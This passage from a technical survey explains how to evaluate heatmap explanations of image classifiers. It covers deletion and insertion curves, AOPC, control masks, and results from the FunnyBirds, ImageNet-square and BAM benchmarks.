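I is the change made to the input, Φ(x) is the importance per unit of change, and E is the average over the changes the tester chooses. The product I · Φ(x) is the drop in f that the explanation predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. An advantage of this measure is that I can be any change, including a random one, not only the replacement of features by a fixed value. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because neighbouring pixels contain most of the information lost when scattered pixels are removed.

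If a heatmap is already in units of the class score, its prediction for a removed part is the importance it gives that part. For the cardinal, the three errors are 1.65, 0.6 and 2.25, and the mean of their squares, the infidelity, is 2.7. A heatmap that gives the beak 6, the wing 3 and the tail 0, exactly double the true values, has a correlation of 1 but an infidelity of 3.75, which is worse than that of the map that ranked the tail first. Infidelity is therefore unsuitable for heatmaps with arbitrary units, and correlation is unaffected when all the importances are too large by the same factor.

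### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two scores that are now standard for heatmaps. For the deletion score, the tester removes pixels from the most to the least important, a fixed number at a time, and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. A good heatmap makes the curve drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For the insertion score, the tester starts from a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.

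Samek and colleagues had earlier measured the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σ (f(x⁰) − f(xᵏ)) ⟩, for k = 0 to L

xᵏ is the image after k removals, L is the total number of removals, and the angle brackets mean an average over images. A larger AOPC is better.

We can compute both scores for the cardinal by removing whole parts instead of pixels and using the class score instead of the probability. The faulty heatmap ranks the tail first, then the beak, then the wing. The class score starts at 4.5, and removing the parts in that order leaves it at 4.5, 1.5 and 0. The area under the curve consists of three strips, each a third wide, with average heights of 4.5, 3.0 and 0.75, so it is 8.25/3 = 2.75. The falls from the original score, including the zero before any removal, are 0, 0, 3.0 and 4.5, so their average, the AOPC, is 7.5/4 = 1.875.

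| Order of removal | Class scores | Deletion area | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak, wing, tail (correct) | 4.5, 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 3.0 |
| Tail, beak, wing (heatmap) | 4.5, 4.5, 1.5, 0 | 2.75 | 1.875 |
| Tail, wing, beak (worst) | 4.5, 4.5, 3.0, 0 | 3.25 | 1.5 |

Starting with a bird that has no parts and adding them in the heatmap's order gives an insertion area of 1.75. The insertion and deletion areas add up to 4.5 for every order here, because the imaginary classifier treats each part separately. In a real network, the two curves can give conflicting results. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image, while insertion starts far from it, and because insertion gives better scores to spread-out heatmaps.

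The two curves also tend to use different fills. For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues restored pixels to a blurred image, because a classifier might mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. For deletion, they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often still make out a small region after it is blurred. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) calculated deletion scores for more than 15 heatmap methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 images, and found that the methods' ranking depended heavily on the fill.

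Both curves depend only on the order of the importances, so a heatmap that gave the beak 34%, the wing 33% and the tail 33% could earn the same perfect score as the correct one. Papers also differ on whether a high or low score is good. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least important pixels first, so a large area under its deletion curve is good.

### Why a probability can hide a response

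Petsiuk and colleagues plotted probabilities, and many later papers do too. In a model with a single yes-or-no output, a sigmoid function turns the class score z into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If removing a part lowers the class score from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. If the score falls from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. The removal effect on the score is 2 in both cases. The probability falls less in the first case because it is saturated, meaning it starts so close to its maximum that even a large loss of evidence barely lowers it.

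Saturation also distorts deletion curves. Suppose the cardinal's class score goes through a sigmoid. Removing the beak lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.82, and then removing the wing lowers it to 0.50. The beak contributes about twice as much to the score as the wing, but removing the wing causes nearly twice the drop in probability because it is removed second, when the sigmoid is less saturated.

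A fall in one class's score can mislead, because with several classes the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. A removal that lowers every class score by 2 changes no probability. *Beyond Mean Foils* (2026) addresses this for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. It takes the fall in the target class's score, before the scores become probabilities, and subtracts the largest fall among the other classes. Subtracting the average fall instead can hide a class that depended more on the removed part. If removing a beak lowers "cardinal" by 3, "tanager" by 4 and eight other species by 0.5 each, the fall for "cardinal" is well above the others' average of 0.9, even though "tanager" fell further.

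### Control masks and the specificity contrast

Even on a suitable scale, a fall after removing the beak proves little, because damage anywhere in the image might have lowered the score. The tester needs a control mask, a similar removal elsewhere in the same image. The specificity contrast is the difference:

specificity contrast = R(relevant part) − R(control mask)

R is the response the tester is studying, which can be the removal effect, the fall in a concept score or the explanation response. If removing the beak lowers the class score by 2.0 and covering an equally large area elsewhere lowers it by 1.8, the contrast is 0.2, and most of the fall was not due to the beak.

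The control edit can be made at a random position or on an unrelated part. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) used both to test concept models on bird photographs. For one model, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept score by 0.437 on average. That drop was 0.355 larger than the drop from random masks, but only 0.153 larger than the drop from blurring unrelated parts. A random mask may cover mostly background, so it mainly controls for damage from the edit. An unrelated part is a stricter control because it also holds information about the bird, which the model may be using for the wrong concept.

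The masks should match in size because a larger one removes more information and makes the image look stranger. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which tests concepts by hiding them, warns that a main mask that is too small understates a concept's effect, while one that is too large disturbs unrelated content.

*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a good recipe for matching controls to the target part. It trains a concept bottleneck model to respond more to the right part than to controls. The controls are other labelled parts in the same image that don't overlap the target and are closest to it in area. It also uses shifted copies of the target's mask, each with at least 95% of its area on the object. These copies match the target's size and shape, and keeping them on the object avoids empty comparisons. Blurring a patch of clear sky, for example, barely changes it.

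A large contrast doesn't guarantee that the relevant part mattered. If removing the beak changes nothing and the control mask raises the class score by 1, the contrast is 1. Yan and colleagues guarded against this in training by also rewarding a fall in the class score when the relevant part was removed and penalising changes in the score when control masks were applied. A tester can guard against it by reporting the two responses separately.

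The control score must also be able to change when parts are removed. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) studied components of models that answer questions about images. It blocked the components' access to the image and measured how far the answer's probability fell, then subtracted the fall for a mismatched photograph from the fall for a matching one. The fall for the mismatched photograph was close to zero, so subtracting it hardly changed the result. The study therefore also had to block randomly chosen components to rule out general damage.

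### Comparisons between models

Comparisons are safest within one model, because two models' responses are rarely in the same units. Saralajew and colleagues compared one model whose concept scores run from −1 to 1 with another whose scores run from 0 to 1, and warned against comparing the raw drops. Class scores have the same problem, because doubling all of a network's class scores doubles every removal effect without changing the predicted label.

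Deletion and insertion areas can be hard to compare between networks, as Petsiuk and colleagues' results show. Their heatmaps had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727 on ResNet-50, against 0.098 and 0.666 on an older network, VGG16. A lower deletion area is better, so ResNet-50 did better only on insertion, though they describe the values as better for ResNet-50. Both areas were larger on ResNet-50 for all four methods in the comparison, possibly just because it gives higher probabilities. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) rescales each model's average curve by its highest and lowest values for this reason.

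Rescaling doesn't remove every difference. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two models that add up four weighted features. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both models output 1 when all the features are present, and both have a perfectly correct explanation. But the AOPC, averaged without the zero at the start, is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second puts most of its weight on one feature.

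Their remedy is to place each AOPC between the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could give:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

The cardinal's heatmap has a normalised score of (1.875 − 1.5)/(3.0 − 1.5) = 0.25. Edin and colleagues worked with text, where trying every order soon becomes impossible, so they had to approximate. A part-removal test with five parts can try every order, because there are only 120. For a single image, normalising never changes which of two heatmaps scores better.

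### The starting score

Deletion areas can differ in the same way between images given to one model, because a high class score has further to fall. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, found a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 between the deletion area and the detector's score on the intact image. On one dataset, the average area was 0.083 for the least confident third of detections and 0.200 for the most confident third. The curves for the most confident detections started higher, so their larger areas do not by themselves show that their explanations were worse.

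One way to correct for different starting scores is to divide each fall by the starting score, so that a fall from 6 to 3 and a fall from 2 to 1 both count as 50%. But Florez-Zela found this ratio unstable when the starting score was low. The ratio also depends on the zero point of the class scores, which is often arbitrary. Adding 10 to every class score changes no prediction, but it turns a fall from 2 to 1 into a fall from 12 to 11, or 8%. Instead of using the ratio, Florez-Zela compared detections with similar starting scores and still found a difference between the two datasets in the middle of the range.

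*Saliency-R1* (2026) uses the model's outputs on the original image and on a blank image as reference points. This avoids an arbitrary zero, but the result then depends on how the model responds to a blank image.

### Signs, exclusions and averages

If removing the tail raises the class score by 2 on one image and lowers it by 2 on another, the average change is zero, while the average absolute change is 2. Signed changes show whether a part supported the class. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), which ranked 23 heatmap methods, found that the sign of the importances matters more than researchers had assumed. Absolute changes reveal effects that cancel out in the signed average, but they also make noise look like a response. If an irrelevant edit moves the score up or down by 0.5 at random, the average absolute change is 0.5. Absolute changes therefore need to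 be compared with those from a control mask. So does an explanation response measured as a distance, because a distance can't be negative either.

Some testers keep only the images that the classifier gets right, as *What Pixels Are Enough?* does, because removing a part reveals little when the true class has a low score to begin with. But the test then leaves out the mistakes, which people may most want explained, and two models will usually be tested on different images. Samek and colleagues avoided the problem by tracking the score of whichever class the model predicted, right or wrong.

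Averaging over parts can hide the most important result. Saralajew and colleagues measured an average fall of 0.437, but the fall was 0.755 when they blurred parts of the head and only 0.135 when they blurred the other parts.

### What a report of the test should state

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that infidelity, AOPC, insertion and several related scores differ in three choices: which altered inputs the tester compares with the original, what counts as a favourable response, and how the tester combines the responses. For a part-removal test, a reader needs to know at least the following:

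- the parts removed, the source and size of the masks, and the fill, with results for a second fill if possible
- the response measured (class score, probability, concept score or change in the explanation), the class it refers to, and whether the figures are signed or normalised
- for a curve, the order of removal, the size of each step and the point at which removal stopped
- the type, number and size of the control masks, and the response to them as well as the contrast
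- the number of images, and the reason for leaving any out
- the results for each part, with their spread across images, beside any overall average

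## Do heatmaps rank parts by how much their removal matters?

Heatmaps for standard image classifiers usually agree only weakly with the effects of removing parts. Much of the evidence comes from FunnyBirds, where the tester removes a part, such as the beak, by rendering the scene again without it instead of covering it up. A similar test on photographs also gives low scores, and heatmap methods published since 2025 have raised them only slightly.

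### Fifty species from five parts

Hesse and colleagues designed 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which combine in 2,592 ways. They picked 50 of these combinations at random to be the species. All the birds share a plain body, which the tester never removes, so no part is left floating. The renderer varies the viewpoint and lighting and adds random objects to the background. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, and a human expert named the right species for 97.4% of the test images.

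The group also tried photographic backgrounds and textured parts, but left them out of the final version because the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed.

Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five parts at random from half of the training images so that the classifiers would learn to handle missing parts. An incomplete bird can fit several species, so the training target gives equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts.

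This training also teaches the classifier to identify birds that are missing a part. Only 50 of the 2,592 combinations are used, so few species differ in just one part. With species chosen at random, a bird without its tail should still match only one species about 86% of the time. The tail, wings and beak alone should identify about four species in five. A good classifier will therefore often keep its prediction when one part is removed, so a test that removes single parts needs to measure the class score.

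### From a heatmap to a set of parts

FunnyBirds needs two things from each explanation: an importance for every part, and a set of parts that count as important.

To score a heatmap, Hesse and colleagues widen each part's mask slightly to include its edges, then add up the values inside. A part counts as important if it receives more than t% of the heatmap's total. They choose t automatically to best balance the risk of including parts that don't matter against the risk of leaving out parts that do. Because they tune t on the same scores it helps to produce, those scores are probably somewhat inflated.

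Other types of explanation need different rules for measuring a part's importance. The form of LIME tested here only marks pixels as important or unimportant. A part counts as important if enough of its pixels are marked important, so parts can't be ranked by importance. For a prototype model, importance depends on how well each prototype matches and how strongly it is connected to the class. Hesse and colleagues warn that comparisons between different types of explanation are not entirely fair.

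### Completeness and contrastivity

The benchmark gives each explanation three main scores from 0 to 1, called completeness, contrastivity and correctness. Completeness depends on P, the set of important parts, and combines four protocols.

The controlled synthetic data check uses the fact that the designers know which parts are enough to identify each species. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the sufficient sets for a species, then

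CSDC = average over images of the largest value of |P ∩ Sᵢ| / |Sᵢ|

The vertical bars count the parts in a set. If the only sufficient set is the beak and tail together, a heatmap that marks the tail but not the beak scores 1/2. The check leaves out misclassified images because the classifier may not have used a sufficient set for them.

The preservation check keeps only the important parts, and the deletion check removes them:

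PC = share of images whose predicted class stays the same when only P is kept

DC = share of images whose predicted class changes when P is removed

A heatmap that marked all five parts would do almost perfectly on all three protocols. Distractibility corrects for this. Let U be the set of bird parts and background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%. Then

D = 1 − average over images of |P ∩ U| / |U|

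If U contains the eyes, the feet and two background objects, and the heatmap marks the eyes, the image scores 0.75. Distractibility counts for half of the total:

completeness = ½ × [(CSDC + PC + DC)/3 + D]

Marking everything would therefore give a completeness of only about 0.5.

Contrastivity measures whether the heatmap changes when the tester asks about a different class. The protocol, called target sensitivity, uses two other species that each share exactly two parts with the bird in the picture. For example, species a might have the same beak and tail, and species b the same wings and feet. The tester computes a heatmap for each species on the same picture:

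TS = average of ½[Aₐ(beak, tail) > A_b(beak, tail)] + ½[A_b(wings, feet) > Aₐ(wings, feet)]

Aₐ and A_b are the summed importances in the two heatmaps, and a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Heatmaps that differed only at random would average 0.5. The test includes only images where removing the parts confirms that the classifier links them to the expected species.

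Background independence describes the classifier rather than the heatmap:

BI = share of background objects for which z_c(x) − z_c(x without the object) < 0.05 × |z_c(x)|

It guards against doing well simply by highlighting everything in the picture. Such a heatmap is correct if the classifier responds to everything, but it isn't much use. The benchmark reports the classifier's accuracy for a similar reason, since a very simple classifier may be easy to explain but bad at its task.

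### Single deletion by hand

Correctness comes from single deletion, which is the comparison test described earlier, applied to all five parts:

SD = ½ + (1/2N) × Σ ρ(A, Δ)

N is the number of images, A the list of part importances, Δ the list of removal effects and ρ Spearman's rank correlation. The formula only rescales the correlation from [−1, 1] to [0, 1].

Suppose the removal effects are 5 for the tail, 4 for the wings, 3 for the beak, 2 for the feet and 1 for the eyes, and a heatmap gets this order right except that it places the beak above the wings. The differences in rank are 0, 1, −1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. With five parts and no ties,

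ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9

so this image scores (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. If the heatmap instead swapped the tail and the eyes, the squares would add up to 32, the correlation would be −0.6 and the score would be 0.2. Random rankings have an average correlation of zero and an average score of 0.5, and a completely reversed ranking scores 0.

A correctness of 0.6 may sound respectable, but it corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.2.

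Near-ties between removal effects can also lower the score. Suppose only the tail affects the class score, and the other four parts have tiny effects whose order is arbitrary. A heatmap that puts the tail first and orders the rest at random averages a correlation of 0.5 and a score of 0.75, even though the tail is the only part that matters. FunnyBirds classifiers can often identify a species from a few parts, so near-ties may explain some of the low scores. They also complicate comparisons between classifiers, because well-separated removal effects are easier to rank.

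### Results for 24 combinations

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of a model and an explanation method. They ran six methods on each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The other six combinations came from two transformer-specific methods and four models with built-in explanations.

The table gives the correctness of five of the six shared methods, with the average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity in brackets. Input × gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the network's internal feature maps into a coarse heatmap. RISE hides random regions many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that kept the class's output high.

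| Heatmap method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.59 (0.81) | 0.65 (0.82) |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.69 (0.83) | 0.53 (0.75) | 0.63 (0.76) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 (0.86) | 0.55 (0.69) | 0.70 (0.66) |
| RISE | 0.73 (0.78) | 0.56 (0.62) | 0.79 (0.77) |
| Input × gradient | 0.55 (0.69) | 0.54 (0.64) | 0.51 (0.57) |

On ResNet-50, all five methods ranked the parts only slightly better than chance. The highest correctness in the study was 0.79, for RISE on the transformer, equivalent to a rank correlation of 0.58. Completeness was usually higher, so the heatmaps were better at finding the important parts than at putting them in order. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods can't reliably convey relative importance, or that one number per region is too simple to describe these networks.

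BagNet had the best overall score, 0.90. It scores patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and combines the results, so its heatmap closely matches how it works. Its contrastivity was 0.99, but its correctness was only 0.76. B-cos, a network whose design pushes its weights to line up with important inputs, had an overall score of 0.82. It was a little more affected by the background, with a background independence of 0.87, compared with 0.99 or 1 for nearly all the other models. ProtoPNet, the prototype model, had the lowest correctness, 0.24.

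The methods ranked differently on different networks. Grad-CAM had the best overall score on VGG16 but was well behind integrated gradients on ResNet-50 and the transformer. Input × gradient narrowly beat RISE on ResNet-50 but was clearly worse on VGG16 and the transformer. A ranking of heatmap methods on one network is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another.

Taking absolute values of integrated gradients raised completeness slightly on all three networks but lowered contrastivity, for example from 0.91 to 0.74 on the transformer. Hesse and colleagues think negative values help identify regions that don't belong to the class in question.

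Two of the overall scores are misleadingly low. LIME has no part importances, so Hesse and colleagues gave it zeros for correctness and contrastivity. This left its overall score at about 0.3, although its completeness was between 0.86 and 0.91. Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers, can't produce a heatmap for a chosen class, so it received a zero for contrastivity. Its overall score was 0.52, but its correctness of 0.76 was among the best.

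Small differences in score also deserve caution. When the group retrained the networks and tested two heatmap methods again, correctness changed by up to 0.031 and the overall score by up to 0.039. Using 2,500 test images instead of 500 changed correctness by up to 0.032. The five methods on ResNet-50 are only 0.06 apart, so their order on that network means little.

### From rendered birds to photographs

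Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset leaves out many difficulties of natural images, and recommend using it together with tests on photographs. Deleting one part at a time also relies on the simplification that the model handles each part independently.

In 2024 the same group published a test for photographs, in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. It divides each ImageNet photograph into 16 squares of equal size, removes one square at a time and compares the removal effects with the importance that the heatmap gives to each square:

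IDSDS = average over images of ρ(importances of the 16 squares, removal effects of the 16 squares)

The initials stand for "in-domain single-deletion score". Unlike the FunnyBirds score, it keeps the correlation's original scale, so random rankings average zero.

The test is called "in-domain" because of how it avoids distribution shift. The testers first fine-tune the classifier for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) with one random square blanked out in half of the images, so the training data has the same mix of intact and edited images as the test. The square's position doesn't depend on what the picture shows, so it can't reveal the class. The same fine-tuned network is used for every heatmap method, whereas ROAR trains new networks for each one.

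The drawback is that the test removes squares instead of parts, and a square can contain half a beak and some sky. The benchmark does not use masks that follow the image's content because the outline of such a mask might leak information about the class.

The next table shows the results of both tests on the same scale as the rank correlation. The first six rows are heatmaps for ResNet-50, and the last two are models that produce their own explanations.

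| Heatmap | FunnyBirds, 5 parts | ImageNet, 16 squares |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random-noise reference | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| RISE | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference, absolute values | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Input × gradient | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| B-cos | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| BagNet | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable because the number of regions differs, but heatmaps for an ordinary ResNet-50 score poorly in both. This makes it unlikely that the low scores on FunnyBirds come only from its artificial images. BagNet scores much higher in both columns, and its 0.80 on ImageNet shows that the ImageNet test can give high values when a model treats regions nearly independently.

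Without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM led with 0.34, against 0.26 for integrated gradients with a random-noise reference. Fine-tuning lowered Grad-CAM's score to 0.24 but left that of integrated gradients at about 0.26. The unfamiliar blank squares had apparently made Grad-CAM look better than it was.

One objection is that fine-tuning changes the classifier that the heatmap is meant to explain. Fine-tuning barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photographs, from 76.12% to 76.92%, but raised it from 41.94% to 53.97% on images missing the square whose removal does the most damage. The original and fine-tuned versions are clearly related, but the probability they gave the target class differed by 0.049 on average. That is more than a third of the 0.133 difference between the original ResNet-50 and VGG16, which has a different design. The scores are therefore firm evidence about the fine-tuned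 network but somewhat weaker evidence about the original.

The ranking of the methods changed little when the setup changed. Filling the removed parts with noise or blur instead of a blank gave rankings that correlated with the original at 0.99 and 0.96, and different training seeds gave correlations of at least 0.996. Dividing the image into 64 squares instead of 16 still gave a correlation of 0.90, but most methods then scored between 0 and 0.06, too low to separate them well.

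The benchmark also compared network designs. Scores fell as ResNets became deeper, from 18 to 152 layers, and most fell when a ResNet-50 became wider. Scores rose when the researchers removed batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values, and most rose further without bias terms, the constants added in each layer. Heatmaps computed for the class score did better than those computed for the probability.

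More accurate networks tended to have less accurate heatmaps. After fine-tuning, BagNet's accuracy was 68.37% and the vision transformer's was 82.74%. Heatmaps did worse on the transformer than on ResNet-50, though in FunnyBirds four of the five methods in the earlier table had higher correctness on the transformer. Heatmaps did better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50 in both tests, so that difference is better supported.

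### Newer heatmaps on the same birds

Several groups have since tested new methods on FunnyBirds. Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, introduced SLOC, which builds a heatmap from random removals. It blacks out random squares of the image in 1,000 different ways and records how far the class probability is above its value for a black image. It then adjusts the heatmap to make the importances in each visible region add up to the response for that region:

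loss = ½ × average over masks of (response − sum of visible importances)² / size of visible region

Two further terms favour smooth heatmaps with few large values. SLOC thus tries to come close to a condition like Sensitivity-n.

On FunnyBirds, Weiss Haddad and colleagues reported that SLOC had the best overall score on both networks they tested, 0.78 on ResNet-50 and 0.88 on ViT-B. On ResNet-50, SLOC's correctness was 0.60, and the other methods were between 0.54 and 0.57. That lead is about as large as the changes from retraining a network. On ViT-B, SLOC's correctness of 0.77 was slightly below RISE's 0.79.

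ConEx combines heatmaps with named concepts. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, normally find the concepts automatically, but for FunnyBirds they supplied the five parts. ConEx locates each concept in the image, blacks out that region and uses the relative fall in the class probability as the concept's weight:

w = (p(x) − p(x without the concept)) / p(x)

The final heatmap adds up the concepts' maps with these weights. ConEx had a correctness of 0.64 on ResNet-50, ahead of 0.61 for the next best method, and a contrastivity of 0.92.

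This comparison favours ConEx in two ways. Unlike the other methods, it had information about which parts the test would remove. It also estimated their importance by removing them, though with a black fill instead of a new rendering. Like Occlusion-1, it therefore has an advantage in a removal test. Its score partly measures agreement between two kinds of removal, though this doesn't make its heatmaps wrong.

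The published numbers also disagree. All three studies below used FunnyBirds and a ResNet-50, and each cell gives correctness, then contrastivity.

| Heatmap method | Original study, 2023 | SLOC study, 2025 | ConEx study, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.56, 0.61 | 0.56, 0.61 | 0.54, 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.55, 0.78 | 0.55, 0.86 | 0.56, 0.68 |
| Ablation-CAM | – | 0.56, 0.80 | 0.61, 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.49 | – |
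| SLOC | – | 0.60, 0.87 | – |
| ConEx | – | – | 0.64, 0.92 |

Ablation-CAM weights a network's feature maps by the effect of switching each one off. Its correctness scores in two studies with overlapping teams differ by 0.05, which is more than ConEx's lead over Ablation-CAM.

Integrated gradients is a more serious case. Its contrastivity was almost perfect in the original study but near the random level in *Soft Local Completeness*. With the original numbers, its overall score on ResNet-50 is 0.81, higher than SLOC's 0.78. The ConEx study left integrated gradients out of its FunnyBirds comparison, and ConEx's three scores also average 0.78. So it is doubtful that either new method beats the best heatmap from 2023 on this network. Different settings for integrated gradients might explain why the two contrastivity results differ, but it isn't possible to tell from the scores alone which is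 right.

Models with built-in explanations still do better. *SIC* (2025) describes a classifier that compares an image with representative training examples. It scored 0.97 for completeness, 0.72 for correctness and 0.95 for contrastivity, an average of 0.88. BagNet scored slightly higher, with an average of 0.90 and a correctness of 0.76.

*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) starts with no information, reveals an image and its edited version step by step, and records the difference between the model's outputs at each step. A difference counts as evidence if it has the same sign as the final difference and as contradiction if it has the opposite sign. If the final difference is negligible, any earlier difference counts as fragility. DECAF did better than the general-purpose heatmap methods it was compared with on FunnyBirds and ImageNet. But if the edited version is the same bird without one part, the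 final difference is the effect of removing that part, so a method that starts from this difference should easily rank the parts correctly.

Making a heatmap more stable doesn't necessarily make it rank pixels better. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, changed integrated gradients to reduce the influence of erratic gradients. On photographs, their heatmaps were on average about 47 times as stable under small changes to the input as the next best method's. On three scores that depend only on the order of the pixels, their average lead was 0.44%.

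Later papers have put FunnyBirds to other uses. *FunnyNodules* (2025) applies the ideas of correctness and contrastivity to a synthetic medical dataset whose attributes the researcher can set. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses the overall FunnyBirds score as a ground truth for judging other heatmap metrics, treating a metric as reliable if it correlates with that score. The overall score may be a weak ground truth because it is an average that can be high when correctness is low. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, an overall score of 0.81 includes a correctness of only 0.59. Hesse and colleagues themselves doubted that a single score could properly compare explanation methods.

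## Do heatmaps change when a part is absent or invisible to the model?

Recomputing a heatmap on an edited image is informative only if the tester knows how the heatmap should change. The change in the model's output when a part is removed provides an estimate, but the pixels used to fill the gap can distort it. Several groups have therefore designed tests where they know in advance part of how the heatmap should change. Some train a classifier on a task where an object is irrelevant, or cut the connections between a region and the class score. Others change the input without changing the output.

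### Two classifiers for the same pictures

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built BAM, a collection of 100,000 composite images. They pasted cutouts of objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, at random positions into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each combination of object and scene has 1,000 images, so the object carries no information about the scene.

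Every picture has two correct labels, for example "dog" and "bamboo forest". Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 on the object labels and another on the scene labels, then measured the accuracy of both on edited images:

| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |

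Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The scene classifier was slightly more accurate without the object than with it, and its confidence rose on most images, presumably because the object had been hiding part of the scene. The dog therefore matters less to this classifier than the part of the scene it hides. The classifier had trained only on scenes with objects, but its accuracy suggests that the unfamiliarity of empty scenes did little harm.

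Yang and Kim also trained ten scene classifiers, the first on data with dogs in one scene class, the second on data with dogs in two, and so on up to all ten. When dogs appear only in bamboo forests, a dog identifies the scene, and removing it lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in six classes or fewer, and by at most two points when they appeared in seven or more. A heatmap should therefore give the dog much less importance for the last four classifiers than for the first six.

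### Scoring a pair of pictures

BAM's three scores are all based on g, the average importance of a region's pixels after the heatmap is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The model contrast score compares the two classifiers on the same images:

MCS = average g of the object for the object classifier − average g of the object for the scene classifier

The input dependence rate compares two images given to the scene classifier:

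IDR = share of images where g(region with the object) < g(same region without the object)

Suppose a heatmap method gives a dog in a bamboo forest an importance of 0.7 for the object classifier and 0.2 for the scene classifier. The difference, 0.5, is this picture's contribution to the model contrast score. The tester then removes the dog and recomputes the scene classifier's heatmap. If the bamboo that was behind the dog gets 0.3, the pair of pictures counts as a success for the input dependence rate, because 0.3 is higher than the dog's 0.2. A method that gave the dog 0.4 and the bamboo 0.3 would fail, because the dog would be rated more important than the bamboo for classifying the scene as a bamboo forest.

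The input independence rate needs a specially made dog. A computer starts with ordinary dog pixels and adjusts them until adding the dog to a scene leaves all the class scores almost unchanged. The region's importance should then stay about the same too:

IIR = share of images where |g(with the dog) − g(without it)| / g(without it) < 10%

The threshold is 10%, so a change from 0.30 to 0.32 (about 7%) passes and a change from 0.30 to 0.40 (33%) fails. Yang and Kim chose this threshold by eye, as the point where they could clearly see a difference in some heatmaps.

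Grad-CAM did best among the heatmap methods. It had the highest model contrast score of them, slightly below that of TCAV, which scores whole concepts and produces no heatmap. Grad-CAM also closely followed the loss of accuracy across the ten scene classifiers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the two best methods on the other two scores, but the plain gradient had a low model contrast score. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, improved that score.

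Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, hardly changed, and the dog's outline stayed visible for all ten scene classifiers. Integrated gradients and input × gradient also did worse than Grad-CAM on all three scores. On the input independence test, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the specially made dog much more importance than the original scene in over 80% of images.

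Some of those failures may not be errors, because an unchanged output shows only that the region's total contribution stayed the same. Suppose the bamboo adds 1 to the class score, while the body of the dog that covers it adds 3 and the head subtracts 2. The score is the same with or without the dog, but Yang and Kim used only the positive values in each heatmap, and these would correctly be larger with the dog. Failures on the input dependence rate are better evidence of a fault, because the accuracy figures show that the dog is usually less useful than what it hides.

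### Networks that cannot use part of the image

A scene classifier might still use the dog a little. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, ruled this out by building a network in which the bottom of the image can't affect the class scores. Their network is a version of VGG16 whose last feature maps have 14 rows. They kept the weights between the lowest nine rows and the next layer at zero throughout training on ImageNet.

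The other five rows still receive some information from further down the image, because each convolution mixes neighbouring positions. The part of the image with no influence is therefore smaller, covering the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the area. The network's accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the cut.

Grad-CAM still highlights the unused strip, because of how it weights the feature maps:

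heatmap = ReLU(Σ α_v B_v), with α_v = the average gradient over all positions in B_v

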